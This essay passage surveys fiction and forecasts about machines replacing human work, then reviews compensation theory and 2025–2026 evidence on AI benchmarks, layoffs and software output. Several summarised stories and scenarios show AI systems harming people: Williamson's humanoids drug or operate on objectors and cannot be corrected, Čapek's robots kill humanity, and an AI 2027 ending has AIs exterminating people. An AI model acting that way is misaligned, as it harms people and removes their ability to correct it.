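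*Player Piano* (Vonnegut, 1952) begins ten years after a war that America won through "know-how". The workers have already rioted and lost, and the government has jailed thousands of them under anti-sabotage laws. Privett, in *On Player Piano*, calls the system a form of state capitalism, in which the state controls production like a corporation and a supercomputer called EPICAC XIV runs the economy. Engineers and managers still have careers. Almost everyone else must choose between the army and a public works corps that mends roads. They have television, washing machines and insurance, and nobody goes hungry.

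The title of Vonnegut's *Player Piano* comes from a scene in a bar. Rudy Hertz, an old machinist, was so good at his job that engineers recorded his hand movements on tape and used it to run the lathes. He puts a coin in the player piano and remarks that you can almost see a ghost at the keys. The tape resembles the one in Wiener's automatic factory. Paul Proteus, the manager of the local works, explains Wiener's two industrial revolutions to his secretary, crediting Wiener by name, and then wonders about a third that would devalue real thinking. Vonnegut also admitted to *Playboy* that he had lifted the plot from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

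Towards the end, the workers rise up and wreck the machines, then start putting them back together. KETR's *The parallels between Vonnegut's science fiction and our modern-day world* (2023) attributes this to their missing the convenience. That may be part of the reason, but Vonnegut's scene suggests they also miss the work. A crowd gathers round a man repairing a vending machine for an orange drink that hardly anyone likes. He had been desperately unhappy, but now he is proud to be doing the work he does best, even though that work is building replacements for men like himself.

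Vonnegut assumes that people need to feel useful and skilled, and that a comfortable income is no substitute. It's hard to tell from the novel whether he is right, because his workers have also been humiliated. They are at the bottom of society because of their test scores, and they live across the river from engineers who still have important jobs. Perhaps they would mind idleness much less if nobody had an important job.

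Iain M. Banks imagined something close to a world without work in his novels about the Culture, a civilisation spread across the galaxy. The series began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Enormously intelligent machines called Minds run the Culture, which has no money. Nobody owns the Minds, since they are citizens themselves. Banks wrote in an essay on the Culture that human labour there is hard to tell apart from play or a hobby. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), a man wipes the tables in a bar although machines could do it, because he and the customers like seeing a clean table. Most people in the Culture seem happy, but Banks is more interested in the exceptions, such as Gurgeh in *The Player of Games* (1988). He is one of the Culture's best game players, and he is bored until he leaves to compete in a cruel empire where the results matter.

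Restrepo worries that people would lose their sense of purpose, but in Banks's fiction most people find something to do and don't much care whether the economy needs it. Neither novelist has evidence about how real people would react, but the difference between their worlds suggests that unemployment among people who still admire the employed may be a poor guide to a society where hardly anyone has a job.

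### Dependence

Samuel Butler worried about machines that gave people too much to do. He read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as a young sheep farmer in New Zealand. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, traces his writing from an 1862 newspaper dialogue about Darwin to his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. He signed the letter "Cellarius", and the *Press* of Christchurch printed it on 13 June 1863.

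Butler argues that machines, which have progressed from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*, are developing far faster than animals and plants ever did. People build improved versions of the machines they find useful, and this does for machines what natural selection does for living things. People also keep adding devices that let machines regulate themselves, and Butler says self-regulation will be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He predicts that machines will eventually be our superiors, and that we will be to them what horses and dogs are to us.

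Butler expects this to be fairly comfortable. Machines need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, so they will look after people as a farmer looks after his animals. Nobody in the letter loses a job, and every day more people are "bound down as slaves to tend" the machines. People still legally own the machines, but Butler thinks ownership matters less than who spends their life serving whom. He ends by proposing that people immediately destroy every machine, and says that if this is impossible, it proves people are already slaves.

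It is unclear how seriously he meant it, since he closes by offering the subject free of charge to the local Philosophical Society. But the last step is a good test of dependence. A society that would starve without its machines cannot carry out a decision to get rid of them, while a person can quit an employer or sell a tool.

In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagines a country that destroyed its modern machines centuries ago, after a professor persuaded people that machines would supplant humanity. The narrator gets into trouble there for carrying a watch. The Erewhonians destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years, a limit they chose after years of argument over whether to keep a mangle popular with washerwomen. They eventually decided the mangle was dangerous, and the limit was just long enough to include it. The dispute over machines also led to a civil war. Another Erewhonian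 writer had argued that machines are extra limbs that make their owners more capable, but he failed to prevent the ban.

In *Erewhon*, Butler explains how he developed these chapters from his newspaper articles, including an enlarged version of the letter that he wrote in 1865. In the preface to the second edition, he denied that the book was influenced by *The Coming Race*, Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel about an advanced people living underground, and called it a mistake to attribute *Erewhon*'s success to that novel's, as many people did. When two similar books appear close together, their similarity is weak evidence that one led to the other. People interested in AI still read Butler. *The Book of Machines*, a post on LessWrong, reprints the machine chapters and expresses surprise that people were discussing such ideas within 15 years of the *Origin*.

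E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) imagines a society that can neither give up its machines nor maintain them. People live underground in small cells and press buttons for food, music, medicine and conversation. They do no physical work and spend their time exchanging mostly second-hand ideas. The Machine belongs to everyone in theory, but no living person understands all of it, and people have begun to worship it. When its repair system starts to fail, they complain, get used to worse music and foul air, and finally die when the Machine stops. Forster later wrote that the story was a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early visions of heaven. He cares more about the loss of direct experience than about jobs, but his plot depends on an effect that models of wages leave out, which is that fewer people know how to do a kind of work once it is automated, making it harder to go back.

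In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines cause harm by working perfectly. Underhill sells household robots in an American town. A rival firm arrives with sleek black humanoids that do everything better than his robots and are free to customers who sign over their property, and his business is soon ruined. Millions of the humanoids act as one under a central machine on a distant planet. Their orders are to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and no human owner can dismiss them or change those orders.

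The humanoids take the last of these duties so seriously that they stop people from driving, using sharp knives or doing laboratory research, since somebody could get hurt. If people are unhappy about this, the humanoids drug them or operate on their brains. Sledge, who invented the humanoids to end war, tries to destroy them and fails. After they operate on him, he cheerfully believes that he only imagined inventing them. Underhill tells the humanoids he is perfectly happy, because he knows what they will do if he isn't. The story ends with him sitting with his hands folded, since there is nothing left for him to do.

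Keynes hoped people would learn to use their leisure well, and Banks filled the Culture with hobbies. Both assumed that people without jobs could choose what to do instead. Williamson drops that assumption. He seems to think that people value work partly because it involves effort and risk, and hobbies that matter to people usually involve those too. He later connected the story with the atomic bomb and his fear that inventions made with the best intentions could end in disaster. His humanoids can cause harm without wanting power, because they follow a badly chosen instruction and are too strong for anyone to correct it.

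### Revolt by the replacements

The Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. The play raises all the problems above and also depicts a massacre. In it, a factory makes robots from artificial flesh mixed in vats. The engineer who designed them started with a human being and left out whatever did not help with work, such as happiness and playing the piano. In the English stage version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the factory's general manager, Domin, explains that the best worker is the cheapest one.

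In Čapek's play, a robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen. It costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food, so a workman would have to accept about 0.3 cents an hour to compete. The commercial manager, Busman, boasts that prices have already fallen by two-thirds and that factories that don't buy robots will go bust. Alquist, the builder, points out that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees, but promises that within ten years goods will be practically free and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist replies that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness".

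Ten years later in the play, the free goods and the self-perfection get little attention. American workers have tried to smash the robots, and other people have armed the robots against the workers. Governments have then bought robots as soldiers and started a series of wars. The harm to workers goes beyond what economists usually count when labour loses its value. Workers could traditionally force concessions through a strike or a mutiny because employers needed them in factories and rulers needed them in armies. In the play they lose both kinds of power at once. Čapek's unemployed also seem unable to use the votes and property that Leontief was counting on.

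Women also stop having children, apparently because nobody needs people any more. This works better as a symbol than as a prediction, while the politics are more realistic. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but the company's shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering robots. One of the scientists says that people would stone anyone who proposed stopping production altogether, because robots are so convenient. Busman insists that even the managers have no real choice, since demand controls output.

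The robots eventually declare humanity a parasite and order each other to kill everyone, preserve the factories and go back to work. Čapek leaves the cause open. Domin's wife, Helena, had persuaded a scientist to make some robots more human, hoping they would understand people better, and one of these robots leads the revolt. But Busman calculates that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and he blames the number of robots instead. In either case, the revolt requires robots that come to want something for themselves, whereas cheap, indifferent robots would have put just as many people out of work.

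The robots spare Alquist because he works with his hands, as they do. A year later they tell him they have mined a billion tons of coal, are running nine million spindles day and night, and have no room left for what they have made. "For whom?" he asks. They had thought it was for future generations of robots, but they can't make more robots because Helena burned the formula.

### Scenarios with dates

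Since 2025, forecasters and investors have used the methods of these stories for a different purpose. *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain month by month and has two endings. Kokotajlo had tried the form in 2021 with "What 2026 Looks Like". Jobs are a side issue in *AI 2027*. By late 2026, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because of AI, people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal, and there is a protest in Washington. In one ending, the AIs kill humanity once they no longer need it, much as in *R.U.R.* In the other, most people live comfortably on a basic income. I know of no evidence that Čapek influenced the plot.

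"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", published on 22 February by the investment research firm Citrini (2026) with the investor Alap Shah, is mainly about unemployment. Citrini and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface, which OODA Loop reprints under the same title. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has just reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

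In the memo, an AI agent that costs $200 a month can do the work of a product manager on $180,000 a year, for little more than 1% of the price. Companies lay off office workers and spend the higher profits on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose sales, cut their own payrolls and buy AI too. The memo's pundits call the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. This raises Alquist's question again, although the likeness may well be accidental.

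The trouble then spreads to the banks. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that borrowers would keep earning roughly what they earned when they took out the loan. Citrini's borrowers had excellent credit and put down 20%, but their loans go bad because their jobs lose their value. The government collects 12% less tax than expected just as more households need its help. Labour's share of the economy falls from 56% in 2024 to 46%, and the gains go mainly to the owners of computing power and AI companies.

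The first half of this closely resembles the 1964 committee's argument about machines, lost wages and falling demand, but with office workers instead of factory workers. Citrini credits the idea to Shah. The added point about mortgages is more distinctive because it explains how losses among fairly well-paid people could spread to everyone else.

Bellamy had also described his own period from an imagined future, and Čapek had characters read out newspaper reports of the robots' advance. Citrini uses both techniques, with dated headlines about house prices and an invented quotation from Kevin Warsh as chair of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. A precise figure like 10.2% makes the memo read like a record of real events, but the precision doesn't make it more accurate. At the end, Citrini reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and that the spiral has not begun.

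Share prices fell the next day. In a LessWrong discussion of the memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a commenter listed falls of 6.6% for DoorDash, 5.8% for Mastercard and 7.2% for American Express, all companies the memo mentions, compared with about 1% for the S&P 500. Commenters also noted that *Barron's* was calling it the "Citrini selloff" and that the *Wall Street Journal* blamed the post. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* credits the memo with moving the Dow Jones index by 821 points. The larger falls among companies in the memo are better evidence of its effect than the overall fall, which also reflects investors' other worries that day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

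The reaction shows that investors found the memo alarming, but it doesn't show that the memo was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities accused the memo's believers of ignoring basic macroeconomics. On LessWrong, one commenter asked why the Federal Reserve couldn't just create money and hand it out. Another replied that the Fed could do this but might not do it in time, and that even a 5% chance of failure would matter to investors. Citrini later said it had received death threats over its hypothetical scenarios, though "only *semi*-credible ones".

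Prediction markets have since taken bets on the scenario. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, it counts as having happened if at least three of five conditions hold before July 2028. Two of the conditions are unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500, but a severe recession with some other cause could also meet both.

Effects on policy are harder to find. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, but this does not show that the scenario influenced policy.

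## The case that work will not run out, and what the data show

Machines have destroyed many jobs in the last two hundred years, but even more new ones have appeared. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) cites an estimate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that more than 60% of American employment in 2018 was in kinds of work that didn't exist in 1940. Someone in 1940 couldn't have predicted most of those jobs, but would have been wrong to conclude that no new ones would appear. People who expect work to continue think today's pessimists are making the same mistake.

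This record is reassuring only if whatever produced it still operates, and not all economists assume it does. In a poll that Schneider and Vipond also cite, 35% to 40% of leading economists agreed that AI would increase long-term unemployment. Compensation theory is an attempt to explain where the new jobs came from, which lets us ask whether they would keep coming.

### How an economy replaces lost jobs

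The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who had worked in the cotton industry, gave an early version of the theory in his *Treatise on Political Economy* (1803). As Küsters and Schneider describe it, Say accepted that machines hurt the workers they displaced, but considered this a "transient evil" for three reasons. Companies adopt machines slowly, so a government has time to employ people on canals, roads and churches. Somebody has to build, install and maintain the machines. And machines make goods cheaper, which benefits all buyers, including workers, and stimulates demand in other industries. Say also thought a ban in one country would be useless, because customers would buy cheaper goods from a country that allowed machines.

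Public works depend on a government's decision, so they are more a remedy for unemployment than a reason to think it won't happen. Later economists kept Say's other two reasons and added several more.

Marx attacked the whole theory in *Capital* (1867) and gave a good reply to the point about building machines. He imagines a carpet manufacturer who dismisses 50 workers, each on £30 a year, and spends the £1,500 on a machine. The price also covers materials and the machine-maker's profit, so too little is left to pay 50 machine-builders, and the manufacturer won't need another machine the next year. Building machines can still employ many people while orders grow, but it rarely replaces all the jobs the machines remove.

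If the manufacturer doesn't cut his prices, the savings become profit. Spending or investing that profit can create jobs, though workers may wait a long time for them, as in Ricardo's example. Displaced workers also compete for other jobs and push wages down, so employers start hiring people for tasks that weren't worth paying for at the old wage. This restores employment, but "compensation" is a strange word for it because workers earn less.

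New kinds of work probably matter most over a century. Cheaper cloth and food left people with money for things earlier generations had never bought, such as cinema tickets and X-rays, and supplying them took workers. This is the hardest part of the theory to test, because it relies on products nobody can describe in advance.

### When a price cut creates jobs

Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 shirts a week, each worker earns £100, and wages are the only cost, so a shirt sells for £10. A machine then doubles what each worker can make. If the machine costs almost nothing and competition passes the savings on to customers, the price falls to £5. The effect on the workers depends on how many more shirts people buy.

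| | Before the machine | If sales triple | If sales rise by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a shirt | £10 | £5 | £5 |
| Shirts sold per week | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| Shirts made per worker | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Workers needed | 100 | 150 | 70 |
| Customers' spending on shirts | £10,000 | £15,000 | £7,000 |

The break-even point is 2,000 shirts. The industry gains jobs if demand is elastic enough, meaning that sales respond strongly enough to the price. Demand for cloth was this elastic for a long time, because many people owned very few clothes and wanted more. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that machines took over 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the United States had about four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830. Food is the standard counterexample, since people who can already eat as much as they like won't eat twice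 as much when the price halves.

The shirt-makers' 30 lost jobs need not be a loss for the whole economy, because if total spending is fixed, cheaper shirts only move work from one industry to another. Customers who used to spend £10,000 a week on shirts now spend £7,000, so they have £3,000 left for other things. If they spend it on haircuts and meals, and hairdressers and cooks also earn £100 a week, it pays for 30 new jobs. In the case where shirt sales triple, customers spend an extra £5,000 a week on shirts. If that money comes from other purchases, 50 people in other industries lose their jobs.

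All of this assumes that the £3,000 ends up with employers who need people. If machines could cut hair and cook more cheaply than people, customers would still spend the money, but it would go to the machines' owners. The owners might spend it on yachts, but other machines would build those. For the same reason, profits and new products would not create jobs, and neither would building machines once machines could build each other. Falling wages would only delay the loss of jobs, as smaller rations would have done for Leontief's horses. Compensation theory explains how money moves around an economy after a machine arrives, but its conclusion about jobs also assumes that people remain the cheapest way to do much of the work the money pays for.

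### Why people might not go the way of horses

The assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do is called the lump-of-labour fallacy. David Schloss, who studied how British employers paid their workers, named it in 1891 after meeting a workman who felt guilty about working fast because he thought he was taking work from someone else. The amount of work grows as a society gets richer and wants more things done, so a machine can take over a task without leaving less work for people.

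An optimist can use this against Leontief's comparison of workers to horses. Horses did a few kinds of work, mostly pulling and carrying, and could not take up other kinds however much the economy grew. People can learn almost anything, so they can move to whatever work is in demand.

This reply holds only if people can do some of the new work better or more cheaply than machines. Demand for transport and ploughing grew enormously in the twentieth century, but horses didn't benefit because tractors and lorries did the additional work. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out that the number of horses and mules in America grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways and the telegraph were spreading. By 1960 there were about three million. Sixty years of growth alongside new technology hadn't guaranteed that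 horses would stay in demand. A pessimist can therefore avoid the fallacy of assuming that work is limited and still expect machines to do the new work.

Comparative advantage, the principle behind gains from trade, is a better answer. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 letters or teach 100 lessons, while a person can write two letters or teach one lesson. If the person spends ten hours teaching ten lessons the AI would otherwise have taught, the AI saves six minutes, in which it can write 100 letters. The person could have written only 20 letters in those ten hours. So the two produce more if the person teaches, even though the AI teaches a hundred times faster.

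The economics blogger Noah Smith made the most optimistic version of this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argued that computing power is limited, so AI will always have something more valuable to do than most of the jobs people do now. As AI gets better at its best uses, using it for anything else becomes more wasteful, and people's wages could go up.

But the gain from trade may be very small. Like Restrepo's plumber, the teacher earns what the freed AI time could produce, which is ten letters for each hour of lessons. If AI time is scarce and a letter sells for £2, that comes to £20. If anyone can rent another AI for £1 an hour, 100 lessons cost £1, and no school will pay a human teacher more than a penny a lesson. The teacher still has a comparative advantage in teaching and would be better off working than not, but nobody can live on a penny an hour.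 Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but their work was worth less than the cost of feeding them.

Smith and Restrepo both accept that the argument can fail if resources such as energy are scarce. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will stay scarce relative to its best uses. Comparative advantage can't settle that question, though people often cite it as if it did.

### Farmers, bootmakers and the fifteen-hour week

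Farming is the largest case on record of new jobs replacing lost ones. Agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 16% in 1945 and 1.9% in about 2000, according to Carolyn Dimitri and colleagues in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (2005). Over the same century, most farm jobs disappeared, but the total number of Americans in work rose fivefold, from about 27 million to about 137 million.

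That is hard to reconcile with any theory that machines normally cause permanent unemployment. However, the change took a hundred years, averaging about 0.4 percentage points a year, so a lot of it could happen as farmers retired and their children chose other work. Factories and offices were also hiring people during that time to do things machines couldn't. The farm record is strong evidence that an economy can absorb a huge displacement of workers when it happens slowly, but only weak evidence about a fast one.

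Job totals also don't show what happened to the people who lost their jobs. Schneider and Vipond describe a study of British bootmaking, in which mechanisation destroyed about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000. The new jobs went to people other than the old bootmakers. When American telephone companies automated their switchboards in the early twentieth century, operators who lost their jobs either stopped working or took lower-paid jobs.

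Hand spinners fared worse. In the late eighteenth century, hand spinning employed up to 20% of British women and children, and spinning machines eliminated it. Few replacement jobs appeared, and the losses lasted at least into the 1830s. The evil Say called transient could therefore outlast a spinner's working life. Historians long tended to overlook this, partly because the spinners were women and nobody kept good records of their employment.

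New technology raised some workers' pay. Wages on steamships averaged 40% more than on sailing ships, but that average included well-paid engineers, and steamships needed fewer able seamen and sailmakers. These cases suggest that new jobs replace old ones in the long run, but that they don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones.

Keynes's forecast was right about living standards. The Maddison Project's historical estimates put income per person in the United States at more than five times its 1930 level, already within the range he predicted. He also predicted a fifteen-hour week, which would come to 780 hours a year.

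Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate in *The Times They Are Not Changin'* (2007) that full-time American workers put in about 2,300 hours a year in 1929. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) now puts the American average at about 1,800, or 35 hours a week over the whole year. That is only a third of the way to 780, and it probably exaggerates the fall because the recent average includes part-time workers. Germans work about 1,340 hours, or 26 a week, which shows that a rich country can choose considerably more leisure than America has, though they too are far from reaching 780 by 2030.

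Annual working hours understate the leisure people gained, because people also spend longer in education and retirement now. Still, Keynes seems to have been wrong that people would soon have enough. They took most of their extra productivity as bigger houses, better medicine and more travel, all of which took work to provide. This supports the optimists' view that demand keeps growing. It doesn't show whether meeting that demand will keep requiring people, since until recently there was no alternative to human work for most of it.

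### Freelance work as a test of AI

The historical argument relies on people being able to do things machines can't, so it matters how quickly machines are catching up. Most AI benchmarks use exam questions or short exercises rather than paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, mostly past work supplied by freelancers hired on the platform Upwork. Each project comes with the original instructions, the necessary files and a human professional's finished work. The projects include product designs, animations, architectural plans and video games.

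The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

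In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By the middle of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced Anthropic's newer version of Fable on 9 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rate of 41.3% for it. The other models in that comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

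Some of the increase comes from giving the AI better resources. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise its drafts. That seems fair, since a business would do the same, but it means that the models don't account for the whole rise from 2.5%. Even so, a sixteenfold increase in about a year is very large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 barely improved on its predecessors in some other benchmarks but calls its gain on this one large and important.

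The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so 41.3% is not the share of jobs that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also left out some work that AI may be rather good at, like back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their platform. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

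The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a game by playing it. So an employer can't rely on task length to decide which work to give them.

Tests of office work also suggest that models are highly capable but have gaps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Models succeeded at roughly 60% of these tasks in mid-2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, they would reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. But success only means work of "minimally sufficient quality", and a firm with high standards might still reject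 a lot of it.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models were given 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and gives the verdict on whether AI could automate Epoch as "not yet". The best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six, which included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. A report of that quality may be a useful draft, but somebody still has to find and fix the errors.

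### What has happened to jobs so far

It is hard to find evidence in national figures that AI is already making labour unnecessary. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards. But hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The American labour force is about 170 million people, so even if none of the laid-off workers had found another job, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. The pace may be increasing. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of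 more than 100,000 such job cuts in the first half of 2026.

These counts could be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may blame its layoffs on AI because that sounds better to investors than bad planning. Another may use AI to avoid replacing people who leave, which nobody counts as a layoff.

Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend. These jobs illustrate Say's point about building machines, and for now they more than offset the announced layoffs. But a laid-off copywriter in Boston is unlikely to become an electrician in Texas, and the construction jobs will last only as long as companies keep building data centres.

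Two studies from 2025 looked for effects that national totals would hide, and people often cite them as though one refuted the other. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly ADP payroll records for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment by age group. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, even after they accounted for other changes at each firm. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak.

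For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average. Their earnings and hours hardly changed, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects of more than 1%.

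Both sets of results could easily be right. The Danish results mostly concern people who already had jobs and run only to 2024, when AI was much weaker, whereas the American ones run to mid-2025 and show a fall in employment among beginners. A company can stop hiring graduates without cutting anyone's pay. Young people just starting work are also such a small part of the labour force that a 13% fall in employment among some of them wouldn't change an average much.

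The American result could also have another explanation. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found the same pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. However, the chatbots of early 2023 were poor substitutes for even a junior programmer, so AI is unlikely to have caused the earliest part of the decline.

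There is some further evidence that the problem is confined to beginners. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. It found tentative evidence that young people were entering exposed occupations about 14% less often, though this result was barely statistically significant.

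Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* suggests a reason. It describes research by Daniotti and colleagues in which less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced programmers became more productive. If AI helps senior programmers get more done but does little for beginners, companies have a reason to prefer senior staff even before AI can do a beginner's job alone. However, one randomised trial in 2025 found that AI agents slowed experienced developers by 19%, though it used older tools.

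### Why more code has not meant much more software

AI went from completing 2.5% of freelance projects to 40% while the unemployment rate stayed low. The best explanation so far comes from software development, where people adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's data to find out when each developer first adopted an AI tool, and compared that person with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. This avoids relying on apparent non-users in 2026, many of whom were probably using AI privately. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

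The effect depends heavily on what one counts. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the developer produces | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
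| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Developers say they can do in minutes what used to take a day, according to MIT's Sloan business school, and the first row suggests they aren't exaggerating. But people still have to review the changes, decide what to build and prepare it for release. Reviewers who can handle 20 changes a day will still get through only 20 when 200 arrive.

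Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how severe this is. Let *A* be the amount of code, let *H* be the amount of human review, and give the two equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

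If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to about 1.26, and so does an infinite amount. Most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, because after that the amount of review limits output.

Another bottleneck may come after release. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose on three of the four marketplaces they studied, with sharp increases on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are bad or people haven't found the good ones yet, and the researchers can't tell which. They also have only indirect measures of quality and no data on software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

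The freelance projects are similarly hard to check. For one of them, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was misshapen. A client would have to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to save on human evaluators, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%.

Failed attempts also cost money. The center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project. If Fable 5 had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the $633 that freelancers charged on average. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to $363 per acceptable result, before paying anybody to pick out the good results. So a rise in capability can have little effect on employment until AI becomes cheaper than people for a whole class of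 work, and then have a large effect.

Slow adoption adds to the delay. Schneider and Vipond note that sailing ships remained in use long into the age of steam, and that American factories still got much of their power from water at the end of the nineteenth century. AI software spreads faster than steam engines did, but companies still have to reorganise around it.

While bottlenecks last, they help workers by making human effort more valuable. The same mathematics implies that removing the last bottleneck would have a much bigger effect than automating everything before it. If AI became good enough to review its own code, releases could suddenly catch up with the 17-fold increase in lines of code, and reviewers would no longer be scarce. Anyone who is optimistic because the effects so far are small is assuming, as compensation theory had to, that some stage of the work will still need people.

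### What would change the picture

A few more years of low unemployment would be only weak evidence that work will not run out. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers do well until automation is far advanced. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs is a better measure. If it fell for several years while the economy grew, and no recession explained the drop, that would be strong evidence against compensation theory.

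Wages in the jobs people move into would be better evidence of whether work is running out than wages in the jobs they lose. Compensation theory is consistent with a collapse in translators' pay, as long as translators can find decent work elsewhere. It is much harder to reconcile with falling pay in most occupations at once, especially if total output is rising quickly. Optimists could be more confident if displaced workers found new jobs at similar pay within a year or two, and if companies resumed hiring beginners in exposed occupations while AI continued to improve.

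Another useful test is whether people keep filling new occupations, which have supplied most of the growth in work since 1940. People filled them because nothing else could. If companies start giving new kinds of work to AI from the start, the main source of replacement jobs will be gone, even if total employment still looks healthy.

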